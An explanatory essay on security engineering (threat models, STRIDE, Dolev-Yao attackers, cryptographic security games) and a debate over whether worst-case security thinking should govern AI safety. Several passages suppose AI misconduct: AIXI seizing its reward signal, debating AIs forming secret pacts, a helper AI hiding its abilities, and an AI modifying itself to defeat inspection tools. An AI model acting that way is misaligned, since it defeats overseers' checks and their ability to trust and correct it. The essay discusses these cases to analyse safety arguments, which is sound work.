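# How security engineers limit attackers, and whether the same limits would hold for AI

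## What security engineers protect, and against whom

Security engineering is building systems that stay dependable when people attack them, parts break or users make mistakes. Security engineers protect bank ledgers, military radios, hospital files, car locks and much ordinary software. They rarely promise that a system cannot fail. Instead, they typically name the attackers it should withstand, make attacks harder, prepare for a successful break-in, and ask someone in charge to accept the remaining risk. These practices are now used as evidence in an argument about artificial intelligence. If an advanced AI system might work against the people who run it, its builders need to know how much protection is enough, and security engineers have decades of experience with intelligent opponents. Whether that experience applies to AI depends on what limits human attackers and whether the same limits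 would hold for AI.

*Engineering Trustworthy Secure Systems* (2022), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines security as freedom from "the conditions that can cause a loss of assets with unacceptable consequences". So someone has to decide which assets count and which losses are unacceptable before anyone can call a system secure.

### An invented clinic

A hypothetical clinic has thirty staff and 40,000 patient records, which it keeps on a server in the back office. Patients book appointments through a website that runs on a small vendor's software and reads from the same server.

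An **asset** is anything of value that the clinic could lose. NIST counts reputation and trust as assets alongside buildings and data, but the clinic's most obvious asset is its records. A stranger might read them, which would be a loss of confidentiality. Somebody might alter them, for example by removing a patient's allergy from the file, which would be a loss of integrity. Or they might become unreadable while patients are waiting to be seen, which would be a loss of availability. CISA's *Common Cybersecurity Terminology* (2020), a glossary from the US cybersecurity agency, defines an attack as an attempt to compromise any of these properties or to gain access without authorisation.

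An **adversary**, or attacker, is someone or something that searches for ways to make a system fail. Official definitions put more weight on motive. CISA's definition requires malicious intent, and NIST's online glossary defines an adversary as any person, group, organisation or government that carries out harmful activities or intends to. The search matters more to an engineer than the motive, because searching is what finds flaws. The clinic's plausible attackers include a gang that locks up medical data for ransom, a resentful former employee whose password still works, a receptionist curious about a neighbour and, if a cabinet minister is a patient, a foreign intelligence service.

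A **vulnerability** is a flaw that an attacker could use. Suppose the booking page has a search box for finding doctors, and the software passes whatever a visitor types to the database as if it were part of a command. An **exploit** is a working method of using the flaw, in this case a line of text that makes the database return the whole patient table. IEEE, the engineers' professional body, points out that a vulnerability does no harm unless someone has both the ability to exploit it and a path to reach it. If the clinic ran the booking software on a machine with no outside connection, the flaw would remain, but the ransom gang could not reach it.

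A **patch** is the vendor's correction, which the clinic then has to install. A **zero-day** is a vulnerability for which the defenders have no fix when an attacker first uses it. NIST's *zero day attack* entry instead describes an attack on a previously unknown flaw, though a flaw with no fix is usually also unknown. Once the flaw is public, people in the trade call it an n-day or one-day, according to TechTarget's *zero-day vulnerability* article. The clinic has only its other protections against a zero-day, but it can install the patch for an n-day. If the office manager puts that off for three weeks because past updates have broken the printer, the gang has those three weeks to exploit the flaw.

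A **failure route** is a sequence of events by which the protection can fail. The search box, the former employee's password, and the water pipe above the server are all examples.

A **threat model** is a description of what the clinic protects, from whom, and what it assumes those people can do. The clinic's might fit on a page. The clinic wants to protect its records against disclosure, alteration and loss. It expects attacks from criminals who work over the internet with tools they can buy, and from staff who misuse their own logins. It assumes that neither group can break modern encryption or steal the server. It leaves out foreign intelligence services, which may be sensible, since a clinic can hardly outspend a state, but it is betting that none will attack. Gaynor, a security practitioner, argues in *The worst truism in information security* that a bad threat model can lead defenders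 to conclude, after rigorous work, that a system is secure enough when its attackers would disagree.

NIST defines **residual risk** as, roughly, the risk that remains after protections are in place. At the clinic, this includes attacks by the intelligence service and attacks that use a zero-day before it is patched. It also includes misuse of records by the receptionist, who needs to open them all day and will sometimes be able to open the wrong one. The clinic's director can pay to reduce this risk or accept it.

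### Chance and search

Engineers worked to keep computers running long before anyone attacked them. This work, called reliability, deals with wear, bad luck and honest mistakes. *Building Secure and Reliable Systems* (Adkins, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) describes a failure at Google in which nobody meant any harm. On 27 September 2012, the company's transport team emailed thousands of employees to say that the wifi password on the staff buses had changed. The employees looked for the new password in an internal password manager built for a small group of administrators. The main copy of the service stopped responding under the load, the traffic moved to the backup copy, and the backup failed in the same way.

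The usual remedy for random faults is redundancy. If the clinic keeps two copies of its database, each is down one day in a thousand, and the faults are independent, then both are down together one day in a million. The faults in the Google outage were not independent, since a single surge took out both copies. An attacker can deliberately make both copies fail, because an exploit that works on the clinic's first server also works on an identical second one. The second server also gives a thief another place to copy the records from. Shostack + Friends Blog's *Reliability and Security* (2004) summarizes the security researcher Crispin Cowan as saying that redundancy can deal with random faults, but flaws that attackers induce need different protections.

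Sometimes the two goals conflict. If an electronic lock on the record room opens when the power fails, staff can escape from a fire, but anyone who can reach the fuse box can get in.

NIST defines a *vulnerability* as a weakness that a threat source could exploit or trigger, on purpose or by accident. The same weakness can be a very different problem in the two cases. Schneier (2001), in *Foreword to Security Engineering by Ross Anderson*, writes that a reliability engineer programs "Murphy's computer", where things go wrong at random, while a security engineer programs "Satan's computer", where an intelligent opponent repeatedly tries to make things go wrong in the worst way at the worst time.

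Schneier took the image of Satan's computer from the Cambridge computer scientists Anderson and Needham. Their paper *Programming Satan's Computer* describes a large British bank that wanted its cash machines to work overnight while its mainframes were busy with other jobs. The bank wrote each customer's encrypted PIN on the card's magnetic strip and gave the machines the key to check it. Nothing tied the PIN to the account number beside it. A criminal with access to a card-encoding machine changed the account number on his own card to someone else's, typed his own PIN, and withdrew the other person's money. He taught others the trick, and the fraud led to at least two criminal trials. Accidental damage from scratches or magnets would practically never have produced such a card, because it would have had to change one valid account number into another and leave everything else intact.

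The contrast is starker in hardware. A 64-bit multiplier accepts 2¹²⁸ pairs of inputs, and customers may never notice if it gets one pair wrong. But an attacker who knows that pair can send a computer using RSA encryption a message designed to make it multiply the pair and, in some set-ups, work out the secret key from a single faulty answer.

*Why Information Security is Hard* (Anderson) uses a simple calculation to show how much the contest between attacker and defender can favor the attacker. It imagines a product like Windows 2000 with a million bugs, each of which turns up on average once in a billion hours of testing, so testers find about one bug per 1,000 hours. Paddy, who works for the IRA and wants a list of informers from a British Army computer, can test for 1,000 hours a year. Brian, the defender, has the source code, dozens of PhDs and 10 million hours of testing a year. In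 the first year Paddy finds one bug and Brian finds about 10,000, but that is only 1% of the total, so the chance that Brian has found Paddy's bug is about 1%. (Anderson prints 100,000 bugs and 10%, which are both ten times too high.) In general, the chance that Brian has found any particular bug after *t* hours is 1 − e^(−*t*/10⁹). After ten years, Paddy has about ten bugs, and the chance that Brian has found any particular one of them is still a little under 10%.

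Anderson considers what might reduce Brian's disadvantage. Perhaps only 1% of the bugs matter for security, in which case Paddy needs a hundred helpers, still a tiny effort compared with Brian's. A better compiler might remove a whole family of bugs at once. Or engineers could make the security-critical part of the system small enough to search completely, though Anderson doubted that the software market would reward anyone for doing so. The model also overstates Paddy's advantage by giving every bug the same odds of discovery. If some bugs are much easier to find than others, both men find the easy ones first, so Brian more often patches the bugs Paddy has found. The model also assumes that Paddy wins as soon as he has one bug, whereas a real intruder would still have to reach the list of informers and get it out without setting off an alarm.

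### What "secure" can mean

Someone who calls a system secure may be claiming that it cannot fail, that a specified attacker cannot make it fail, or that it will sometimes fail but its owner can survive the failures. These claims need different evidence, and many arguments arise because people mistake one claim for another.

For the clinic, "no failure route exists" would mean that nobody could get at a record by any means, including bribing the receptionist, no matter how much money or time they had. Testing cannot establish this. NIST notes that observation can show that a system is insecure, but not that an arbitrary system is secure. Mathematical proof can do more, but only for properties and assumptions that somebody has written down. Flaws can go unnoticed for years even in very small designs, such as the cryptographic protocols of roughly two to five messages that Anderson and Needham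 collect. Denning and Sacco proposed one of these in 1982, and only in 1994 did Abadi notice that the recipient of a message could use it to impersonate the sender.

That collection included a protocol that Needham and Schroeder published in 1978 for two parties to confirm each other's identity. In its short form, Alice sends Bob her name and a fresh random number, encrypted so that only Bob can read them. Bob returns her number with one of his own, encrypted so that only Alice can read them. Alice sends Bob's number back, and Bob concludes that he is dealing with Alice, since nobody else could have read the message containing it.

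In 1995 Lowe published an attack on the Needham-Schroeder public-key authentication protocol. Alice opens a conversation with Charlie, who is dishonest. Charlie re-encrypts her opening message and sends it to Bob as though it came straight from Alice. Charlie cannot read Bob's reply, so he forwards it to her. Alice takes it for Charlie's answer, decrypts the number Bob put in it and sends that number to Charlie, who passes it to Bob. Bob now believes that Charlie is Alice. Putting the parties' names inside the messages is an easy fix.

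Whether Lowe had broken the protocol depends on what its designers had claimed. Paulson (2022), in *Verifying cryptographic protocols, I*, recalls that Needham was "jolly annoyed" by the talk of an attack. Needham and Schroeder's 1978 paper had assumed an intruder who controls the network and can copy, alter, replay or forge messages, but who is not a recognised user. Lowe's attack doesn't work for that intruder. It requires a dishonest recognised user like Charlie, a possibility that only later researchers allowed for. Needham's complaint was fair, but anyone running the protocol on a network with such a user was still vulnerable to the attack.

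The clinic could make a similarly limited claim, that the ransom gang cannot reach the records with the tools it can buy. The director can check this, at least roughly, by hiring testers to try to reach them. The claim stops being true when the gang gets better tools, and it does not cover what happens when the minister registers as a patient.

The claim that failures are survivable depends on limiting losses, which NIST distinguishes from preventing them. NIST concedes that nobody can guarantee that no loss will occur. Limiting a loss means restricting how far it spreads, how long it lasts or how much is lost, and recovering what can still be recovered. If the gang encrypts the clinic's server on Monday, the clinic can survive the attack by restoring Sunday night's backup. But a backup can't restore confidentiality once a stranger has seen 40,000 diagnoses. The clinic can only reduce the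 number exposed, for instance by letting the website fetch one record at a time and cutting it off after fifty in an hour.

NIST judges a finished system by whether it is "adequately secure". The system must meet a minimum tolerable level of security and, beyond that, be as secure as is reasonably practicable, meaning that any further gain would take too much money or time, or reduce performance too much. NIST accepts that such a system may still contain conditions that lead to harm.

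Some AI safety writers cite computer security as the model of worst-case thinking. The best-known example is Eliezer Yudkowsky's dialogue on the "security mindset". These writers think the builders of a powerful AI should come close to ruling out every route to failure, because the AI might search for such routes itself and could need only one. Critics answer that working security engineers accept compromises every day. Gaynor, writing about ordinary software, rejects the saying that attackers need one vulnerability while defenders need to be perfect, and argues that defenders are winning as long as breaking in undetected costs more than the assets are worth. That test assumes an attacker who weighs costs and has something to lose from getting caught. Most human attackers fit this description, and the dispute is over whether a misaligned AI, one that pursues aims its developers did not intend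 and would reject, would also fit it.

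## The worst-case standard in security and in AI safety writing

The worst-case standard is the demand that a system be safe against every possible attack, not only the likely ones. The phrase "security mindset" comes from Schneier's essay *The Security Mindset* (2008), where it means something much less demanding, the habit of noticing how people could make a thing fail. When Schneier and a friend opened a toy ant farm, they found a card to send to the manufacturer, which would then mail out the ants. The friend was surprised that anyone could get ants by mail, while Schneier was more interested that the company would send live ants to any address a customer wrote down. In another of his examples, a student collects her car from a dealership's service desk by giving only her last name. Schneier wonders whether the dealership would be liable for a theft and whether its insurance would pay,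 so he allows that the lax security may make business sense.

The Cornell computer scientist Fred Schneider begins *Blueprint for a Science of Cybersecurity* (2011) by saying that a secure system "must defend against all possible attacks", including those unknown to the defender. Taken alone, that is the worst-case standard. But he then denies that security requires perfect design, and compares it to health, which doctors can improve but never perfect. He wants the field to discover laws stating that a given class of defences enforces a given class of policies despite a given class of attacks. In a law of that form, "all possible attacks" means all attacks in the stated class, such as those open to the network intruder whom Needham and Schroeder assumed, and the defence has to be complete only against that class.

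Herley (2016), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, quotes Schneider's opening sentence and works out what follows from taking it literally. If Alice must block every attack to be safe, then blocking all but one leaves her no better off than blocking none, and almost any single precaution is worthless. Herley doubts that Schneider or anyone else in the field thinks this way, writing that "nobody seriously believes that all effort short of perfection is wasted". He objects that security people state the absolute rule, soften it with advice to protect things in proportion to their value, and never say when the rule applies. His own answer is based on what attackers can earn, and under it the absolute rule still holds if the asset is infinitely valuable or attacks cost nothing. A writer who expects a misaligned AI to kill everyone can argue that the value at stake is close enough to infinite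 for the rule to apply.

### Coral and Amber

*Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017) is a fictional dialogue by Eliezer Yudkowsky, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded. Amber, a philanthropist, asks why secure software is harder to write than software that merely works. Coral, a security professional, describes a program that takes one kilobyte of input, which allows 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ possible inputs, or about 10²⁴⁰⁰. If 10¹⁰⁰ of them make the program misbehave, a random input has a 1 in 10²³⁰⁰ chance of being a bad one, and at a billion random inputs a second the universe would end before one turned up. But an attacker who understands the program may be able to construct a bad input directly, as with the faulty multiplier.

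Coral also cares more about the search than the motive. Yudkowsky's earlier page, *AI safety mindset*, has an example with no attacker. AIXI, a theoretical AI design by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, does whatever will maximise a numerical reward signal. Hutter imagined that its programmers would train it to behave by controlling the signal. His student Nick Hay, among others, pointed out that AIXI could collect more reward by seizing the signal from the programmers. AIXI would then be working as designed, since the design consists of searching for the highest reward.

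Amber then suggests protecting the computer's password file by encrypting it and hiding the key elsewhere on the disk. Coral objects that the computer must still be able to recover the passwords to check them, so an attacker may be able to trick it into doing so. Coral would instead store a one-way hash of each password, a scrambled version that is easy to compute but impractical to reverse. The computer hashes whatever the user types and compares the result with the stored hash, so a thief who reads the file doesn't get a password to type in. Coral calls Amber's method of imagining attacks and blocking them "ordinary paranoia". The security mindset, as Yudkowsky uses the term, also removes assumptions that safety depends on, in this case the assumption that nobody can read the file.

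Coral asks why, if two hiding places beat one, we shouldn't hide seven keys. Seven keys on one disk can all fail at once, like the two copies of Google's password manager, because a flaw that lets a thief read the disk directly exposes every key. Each new hiding place also adds code that could contain such a flaw. Layers help when they fail separately. Lohn (2026), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, models attackers creative enough to make every attempt different, and finds that small increases in the number or quality of defences can offset far larger increases in attack. For example, if barriers are independent, adding one that stops 99 attempts in 100 cancels a hundredfold rise in attempts.

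Coral advises writing down the story of why a system is safe and reducing it to factual claims that someone can doubt one at a time. "Nobody can guess the password" is no use, because it only restates the hope. Coral would replace it with the claims that every password has at least 50 bits of entropy (it is as hard to guess as 50 coin tosses) and that no attacker gets more than a trillion tries. The limit on tries rests on the further claims that the system rejects attempts less than a second apart, that the attacker keeps going for less than a month, and that the attacker opens fewer than 300,000 connections at once. A month at that rate comes to about 780 billion tries, which is within the limit. The argument covers only attackers who stay within these limits, and even they could succeed. Fifty bits allow about 1.1 quadrillion passwords, so an attacker who used the full trillion tries would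 have roughly a one in 1,100 chance of getting in.

Coral agrees with Amber that hashing does not make a system absolutely secure. A user might still choose "password" as a password, or an attacker might read the password from memory just after the user enters it. Coral also wants fallbacks, including a file system that refuses to show the password file. But Coral insists on a primary line of defence that is "supposed to just work and be unassailable", rather than a series of weaker ones. This is consistent with the concession to Amber if "unassailable" describes one component under written assumptions, much like Schneider's classes of attack. If it describes the whole system, it contradicts that concession.

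### A strong reading and a moderate one

On a strong reading of the worst-case standard, nobody should run a powerful AI while there is any way it could fail. A moderate reading requires only that the argument for the AI's safety rest on few assumptions, all of them checked, and not on guesses about what an opponent will overlook. The moderate reading is close to ordinary professional advice. Herley, interviewed in IEEE's *Cormac Herley Rethinks How We Measure Cybercrime's Impact and Cybersecurity's Effectiveness*, says that every security claim holds only under certain assumptions and that people must understand accurately what those are.

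In *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity*, Yampolskiy and Spellchecker (2016) apply the worst-case standard to AI in its strongest form. They write that cybersecurity aims to reduce the number of successful attacks, whereas AI safety must let no attacks past the safety mechanisms, because a single failure of a superintelligent system might leave no chance of recovery. They also think this is unachievable, since every security system eventually fails. Accepting both claims gives a reason not to build such a system, but no way to tell which designs are better.

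Yudkowsky is harder to classify. In *AI safety mindset*, he wants designs that defeat every attack "that our opponents can cognitively access". This limits the opponent, though only loosely if the opponent is a superintelligence. He also notes that cryptographers use RSA encryption without a proof that it is unbreakable. His second dialogue, *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, makes the standard depend on what there is to lose. Coral says that shipping software and fixing its bugs later is not the wrong decision if the software is offline, handles no money or valuable data and can't injure anyone. Amber has invested in a company that is building drones to buy and sell goods. Coral asks whether the drones carry only a small part of the company's cash, and whether the company could reimburse every customer for a full day's losses. The answer is no, and Coral says that making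 such a novel system robust will add at least two years or 50% to the development time, whichever is less.

A reader who had worked in fraud prevention objected in the comments that banks behave sensibly without the security mindset. Fraud costs them a tiny fraction of their yearly spending and would put them out of business only if it grew a hundredfold, so they skip the more elaborate precautions that experts recommend. Coral could accept this, because a bank can absorb its fraud losses and reimburse its customers.

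The pseudonymous elspood, who has attacked and defended computer systems for a living since 2000, comes closer to the strong reading. elspood's *Security Mindset* (2022) describes a client that failed its annual test every year because of the same flaw, which let an attacker plant code in a web page. Each time, the client filtered out the attack text in the latest report, and elspood found new text that got through. The real fix was to make the page display user input as text and never run it as code. elspood spent years looking for fixes that, like this one, make it impossible for developers to introduce a whole class of flaw, and found them for roughly 80% of web application vulnerabilities. These fixes often took powers away from developers, such as direct control of memory, and elspood doubts that most AI research agendas could be carried out under similar restrictions.

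For anything beyond that, elspood thinks real assurance requires formal proofs that are out of reach, and guesses that only a few substantial programs could offer million-dollar rewards for flaws for a year without having to pay one. Companies accept this because breaches rarely put them out of business. The retailer TJX had one of the largest data breaches in history and paid millions in fines, but its share price soon recovered. elspood expects no recovery from an unaligned superintelligence. That expectation makes the standard severe more than elspood's twenty years of experience does, and it can't come from that experience, because the companies involved survived their software's repeated failures.

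Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, returned to the comparison in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The chapter "A Cursed Problem" likens aligning a superintelligence to building space probes, nuclear reactors and secure computers. According to Kraus's summary of the security part in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (2025), defences must hold against all the exotic edge cases an intelligent adversary might exploit, and here the adversary could be the superintelligence itself. That is close to the strong reading, but the book's goal is looser. Its *Resources for Chapter 10* define alignment as getting useful work from a superintelligence "reliably and without causing a catastrophe", which allows for smaller failures. Kraus replies that historical analogies can mislead when a technology has no clear precedent, and Quintin Pope, in *My objections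 to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, disputes that the security mindset suits machine learning.

### An opponent built to pass every check

lc, another pseudonymous writer on LessWrong, the forum where much of this debate takes place, thinks AI safety writers have forgotten how much of security depends on the particular enemy. lc's *Extreme Security* starts by asking why "password" is a bad password. It is bad because attackers are likely to try it. If some quirk of psychology guaranteed that they never would, it would be excellent. Security engineers prefer passwords that stay strong even when the attacker knows how the user chose them, such as 18 random hexadecimal characters, which allow 2⁷² possibilities. But not everyone can afford that kind of protection everywhere. Some high-frequency traders knowingly leave exploitable bugs in place to save a millisecond, and racketeers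 have to decide whom to trust. They plan for the opponents they expect to face, and lc sees nothing incomplete about that.

In the AI debates that lc caricatures, Alice proposes a tool that reveals what an AI is optimising, Charlie proposes setting two AIs to debate each other, and Denice proposes using weaker AIs to help with the hardest alignment problems. Bob answers each proposal by imagining an AI with exactly the trait needed to defeat it. Alice's AI has modified itself in anticipation of the tool, Charlie's debaters make a secret pact, and Denice's helper is hiding its real abilities. lc says Bob is fighting an imaginary supervillain who designed the AI to pass the checks, when the real AI will come out of a particular training process. Anyone who says that a check will fail, rather than that it is very risky, should show that training is likely to produce such an AI. lc admits to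 possibly misrepresenting the people Bob stands for, and concedes that arguments from how training works are too fragile to stake the world on.

One commenter replied that Bob doesn't need a supervillain, because developers will discard systems that fail their checks and keep only those that are aligned or are misaligned in a way the checks miss. Suppose one candidate in a million is aligned and the checks wrongly pass one misaligned candidate in a thousand. Then about a thousand misaligned candidates pass for every aligned one. If one candidate in ten is aligned, the same checks pass about 110 aligned candidates for every misaligned one. The reply works only if aligned systems are very rare compared with the checks' mistakes, and neither lc nor the commenter offers a measurement of either rate.

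lc's other complaint is about evidence. lc's *POC || GTFO culture as partial antidote to alignment wordcelism* (2023) takes its title from a rude hackers' rule that means, roughly, "show a working proof of concept or go away". Warnings are cheap in security, because people remember the ones that come true and forget the rest. Newcomers also keep inventing attacks that almost work, since they don't know what the defenders have already thought of. lc compares them to chess players who "see ghosts", meaning threats that aren't on the board.

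The post illustrates the rule with fingerd, a small network program that an internet worm exploited in 1988. In lc's first version of the story, a partygoer warns its programmer that an overlong message might overwrite memory, and guesses that an attacker would use this to replace the program's code. The programmer write-protects the code, which defends against the wrong attack. In the second version, the programmer demands a demonstration. The partygoer spends eight weeks on one and discovers that the long message can make the program jump to instructions hidden in the message. Together they decide to stop the computer from running anything stored in the part of memory that holds the message.

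lc concedes that the worm's author would have won anyway, by using a cleverer technique a few years early. What neither character thought of was changing the language or the compiler so that messages could not corrupt memory at all, and lc says so. Coral would have given the same advice. The demonstration corrected a false picture of the attack, but the lasting cure was to remove an assumption, so lc's best example supports the moderate reading.

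The rule also suits some claims better than others. It is fair to ask someone who claims to have found a specific flaw to demonstrate it. But someone who claims that a system has no serious flaws should give an argument for that, and a critic can doubt the claim without having a working exploit. Some demonstrations would be reckless to attempt. One commenter on lc's post welcomed the growing emphasis on experiments but did not want a misaligned superintelligence built as a proof of concept. The commenter suggested that people with arguments but no evidence should admit they are unsure.

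### How far the caricature charge reaches

Critics who call the worst-case standard a caricature of security are right about the strong reading, which Herley, Schneider and even Coral reject for ordinary software. But the critics did not invent that reading, since Yampolskiy and Spellchecker explicitly apply it to AI. Bob's position is somewhere in between. If he says that Alice's tool will fail, he should give her a reason to expect a mind that can defeat it. If he says that her plan assumes training never produces such a mind, and asks why she believes that, he is doing what Coral recommends, and lc has little to object to.

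The charge is more serious where Yudkowsky applies the moderate method to AI himself. When someone told him that an AI was unlikely to improve itself very fast, he answered that the code "should just never hurt you", whatever the speed. His modest remedy was to measure the improvement and, once it passed a set amount, suspend the system until a programmer had checked it. But MIRI's dialogue goes on to say that if an AI would hurt people after gaining unlimited power in a millisecond, its builders have already built the wrong thing, even if it never gains that power. This removes every assumption about what the AI can do, and such assumptions normally make up much of a threat model. Safety then depends almost entirely on the assumption that the AI is not searching for anything harmful. Coral could rely on the hash in this way to protect passwords, but for AI Yudkowsky offers only a sketch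 of a safety claim, in which training can reach only a "subspace Q with properties P", and he says it still needs reducing to plainer facts.

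## How a threat model limits what the attacker is assumed to do

No defence can stop an attacker who can do anything, so an engineer has to assume some limits on the attacker's abilities before designing one. Threat modelling means choosing those assumptions and writing them down. Adam Shostack, a consultant who used to work on threat modelling at Microsoft, organises it around four questions: What are we working on? What can go wrong? What are we going to do about it? Did we do a good job?

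### The clinic's four answers

The clinic can answer Shostack's first question with a drawing. It shows the main asset, the records on the server in the back office, and the entry points: the booking website, the staff logins, the vendor's software updates and the office door. A line called a trust boundary marks each place where data passes from people the clinic doesn't control to machines it does control. The website's search box sits on one of these lines, so the software should treat any input there as potentially malicious.

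For the second question, many engineers use STRIDE, a checklist that Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg wrote at Microsoft in 1999. Each letter stands for a kind of attack.

| Category | What the attacker does | Example at the clinic | A possible defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Pretends to be someone else | A former employee logs in with an old password | Close accounts on the day people leave |
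| Tampering | Changes data or software | Someone deletes a patient's allergy | Let only clinicians edit files, and keep old versions |
| Repudiation | Denies having done something | The receptionist denies opening a neighbour's file | Log every file opened, where staff can't edit the log |
| Information disclosure | Reads what should be private | A stranger's search returns the whole patient table | Make the database treat typed text as text, never as a command |
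| Denial of service | Stops the system working | A gang encrypts the server | Keep backups offline |
| Elevation of privilege | Gains powers nobody granted | A patient's booking account opens the administrator's page | Check permissions at every request |

A director worried about thieves might never think of repudiation without the checklist. It doesn't help much with priorities, because it leaves out who would attack and how likely they are to try. The categories also overlap, since a flaw that lets a stranger read the patient table may also let them alter it.

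So the clinic also lists its attackers and what each can do. The ransom gang can reach the website from anywhere and buy exploits, but it has nobody in the building. The receptionist has a valid login and works near the server, and the clinic assumes she can't program. The former employee has an old password and knows how the office runs. A better lock on the server room wouldn't stop the gang, and a firewall wouldn't stop the receptionist because it filters traffic from outside.

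To answer the third question, the clinic decides for each threat whether to reduce it, remove the feature that creates it, pass the cost to an insurer or accept the risk. It also lists the threats it has excluded. It excludes the foreign intelligence service because it thinks the service won't bother to attack, and code-breaking because it thinks its attackers can't do it. The first assumption could fail if the minister registers as a patient and the service takes an interest, and the second only if somebody discovers a way to break the code. The clinic should therefore record the reason for each exclusion and what would make it reconsider. Some of the best-known attacks in the field came through channels that the defenders had excluded.

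To answer Shostack's fourth question, the clinic reviews its work by checking that every entry point in the drawing has a defence, that the defences are switched on, and that the drawing still matches the office.

### Attackers defined by rules

Researchers who want to prove that a system is secure need a more exact description of the attacker. In 1983 Danny Dolev and Andrew Yao published one for protocols like Needham and Schroeder's. The Dolev-Yao attacker controls the whole network and can read, block, replay, redirect or replace any message. The attacker may also be a recognised user, so the model covers dishonest Charlie, whom Needham and Schroeder had left out. But the attacker can't break the encryption, so without the right key Charlie can copy and forward an encrypted message but can't decrypt it.

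Charlie, the attacker, can sometimes learn a secret without breaking any encryption. In one of Dolev and Yao's examples, Alice encrypts a secret so that only Bob can read it and attaches her name unencrypted. Bob confirms receipt by sending the secret back, encrypted for whoever is named on the message. Charlie intercepts Alice's message, replaces her name with his own and forwards it to Bob, who sends the secret back encrypted for Charlie.

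Putting Alice's name inside the encryption, next to the secret, stops this. Dolev and Yao then showed that an extra layer of encryption can make the protocol insecure again. Suppose Alice encrypts the secret, adds her name and encrypts the result again, and Bob replies in the same way. Charlie can put Bob's reply inside a new message of his own and send it to Alice. Following the protocol, she removes two layers of encryption and sends him what she finds. After he does this twice, he has the secret.

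Few engineers would find that attack by imagining what a thief might try. But the model's rules are so simple that Dolev and Yao could give procedures for deciding whether any sequence of moves reveals the secret in some families of protocols. Later researchers used the same model to build tools that produce machine-checked proofs. The proofs don't cover an attacker who steals a key from a computer's memory or learns something from the length of a message, because the model doesn't include those moves.

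Under Kerckhoffs's principle, engineers assume the attacker knows the full design. The linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote in 1883 that a military cipher must not depend on a secret design and should cause no trouble if it fell into enemy hands. Only the key has to stay secret. Too many people learn a design for it to stay secret long, and replacing it is slow. If the clinic protects its administrator's page only with an odd web address, every former employee knows the way in, whereas it could change a password in a minute. lc's random 18-character password follows the same principle.

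### Any strategy, within a limit on computing

The one-time pad is a form of encryption that needs no limit on the attacker's computing power. It combines each bit of a message with a random bit that both sides share and never reuse. Claude Shannon proved in the 1940s that the encrypted message reveals nothing about the original except its length. He also proved that perfect secrecy needs a key at least as long as everything it protects, so the clinic would have to give each patient a supply of random bits before they could use the website.

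Modern cryptographers use short keys and give up perfect secrecy. They usually define security with a game. The attacker picks two messages, perhaps "allergic to penicillin" and "no allergies". The defender tosses a coin to choose one, encrypts it and gives the result to the attacker, who has to guess which message it was. A scheme is secure up to *t* steps with margin *ε* if no attacker who computes for at most *t* steps is right with probability greater than ½ + *ε*. The definition covers every method that fits within *t* steps, including methods nobody has thought of yet.

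The size of *t* depends on the key. A 128-bit key is a string of 128 ones and zeros, so there are 2¹²⁸, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸, possible keys. Suppose an attacker can try 10¹⁸ keys a second. This is a generous assumption, because the fastest supercomputers manage only around that many arithmetic operations a second, and testing a key takes many operations. Trying every key would take 3.4 × 10²⁰ seconds, which is about 11 trillion years, or nearly 800 times the age of the universe. An attacker who gave up after one year would have about a one in 11 trillion chance of having found the key. The US government's 1977 encryption standard, DES, had 56-bit keys, and the same machine could try all of those in less than a tenth of a second.

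Within this limit, the defender still assumes a worst-case attacker. The defender restricts how much the attacker can compute but assumes nothing about which method they will choose or what they will overlook. The resulting security claim covers every attack in a stated class, which is the form Schneider wanted. Critics of the worst-case standard are right that cryptographers restrict the attacker before they promise anything, but Coral is also right that, after doing so, their argument shouldn't depend on the attacker being unimaginative.

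The calculation about keys assumes that guessing is the best method available. Cryptographers look for better ones by attacking weakened versions of a cipher to see how much margin the full version has. AES, the cipher that replaced DES, scrambles data in ten rounds when it uses a 128-bit key. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the AI company's researchers used one of its models to find a new attack on a version of AES with fewer rounds, and that they also significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme. Neither result affected any system in use.

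### Mossad or not-Mossad

James Mickens, then a researcher at Microsoft, made fun of elaborate threat models in a 2014 column called *This World of Ours*. In real life, he wrote, "you're either dealing with Mossad or not-Mossad", referring to Israel's foreign intelligence service. He said that people facing any other attacker will probably be fine if they choose a good password and ignore emails from suspicious pharmacies, but that Mossad will kill its targets even if they encrypt their web traffic. He imagined its agents using a drone to replace a victim's phone with a phone-shaped piece of uranium.

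Practitioners repeat the joke because people do make the mistake of worrying about exotic attacks while the office still uses "password" as a password. As a threat model for the clinic, it is incomplete. The receptionist isn't Mossad, but a good password won't stop someone who is supposed to have it. Ransom gangs sometimes use zero-days. Intelligence services also carry out cheap, routine break-ins against thousands of ordinary organisations, and ordinary precautions stop some of these. The joke also leaves out changes in attackers' abilities. A technique that only a state can use this year may be for sale in a few years.

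### Weaknesses inside the limit

The clinic's model, like Dolev and Yao's, assumes that the attacker can't break the encryption. A patient's browser and the booking website start without a shared secret key, so they use public-key cryptography to agree on one over a network that anyone might be listening to. The two main older systems are RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that each company had independently discovered weaknesses in encryption that internet users rely on, while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the mathematics, so they are as old as the algorithms, and the clinic's assumption may have been partly false when it was written.

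The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government before announcing them. They didn't name the algorithms, and they are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They said the findings were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. Those standards are algorithms designed to resist attacks by a large quantum computer, which could break both RSA and elliptic curves.

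Official confirmation had come on 2 December, when the White House cyber office, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the US cybersecurity agency said in a joint statement that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use". The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but the NSA separately told the operators of the most sensitive US networks to speed up their move to post-quantum algorithms immediately. The next day Ollie Whitehouse, the chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told journalists that the discovery was new and valid, according to Martin (2026) in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*. Whitehouse didn't expect criminals to be able to exploit it and said that it would remain "the domain of national security", which in Mickens's terms means that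 only Mossad could use it.

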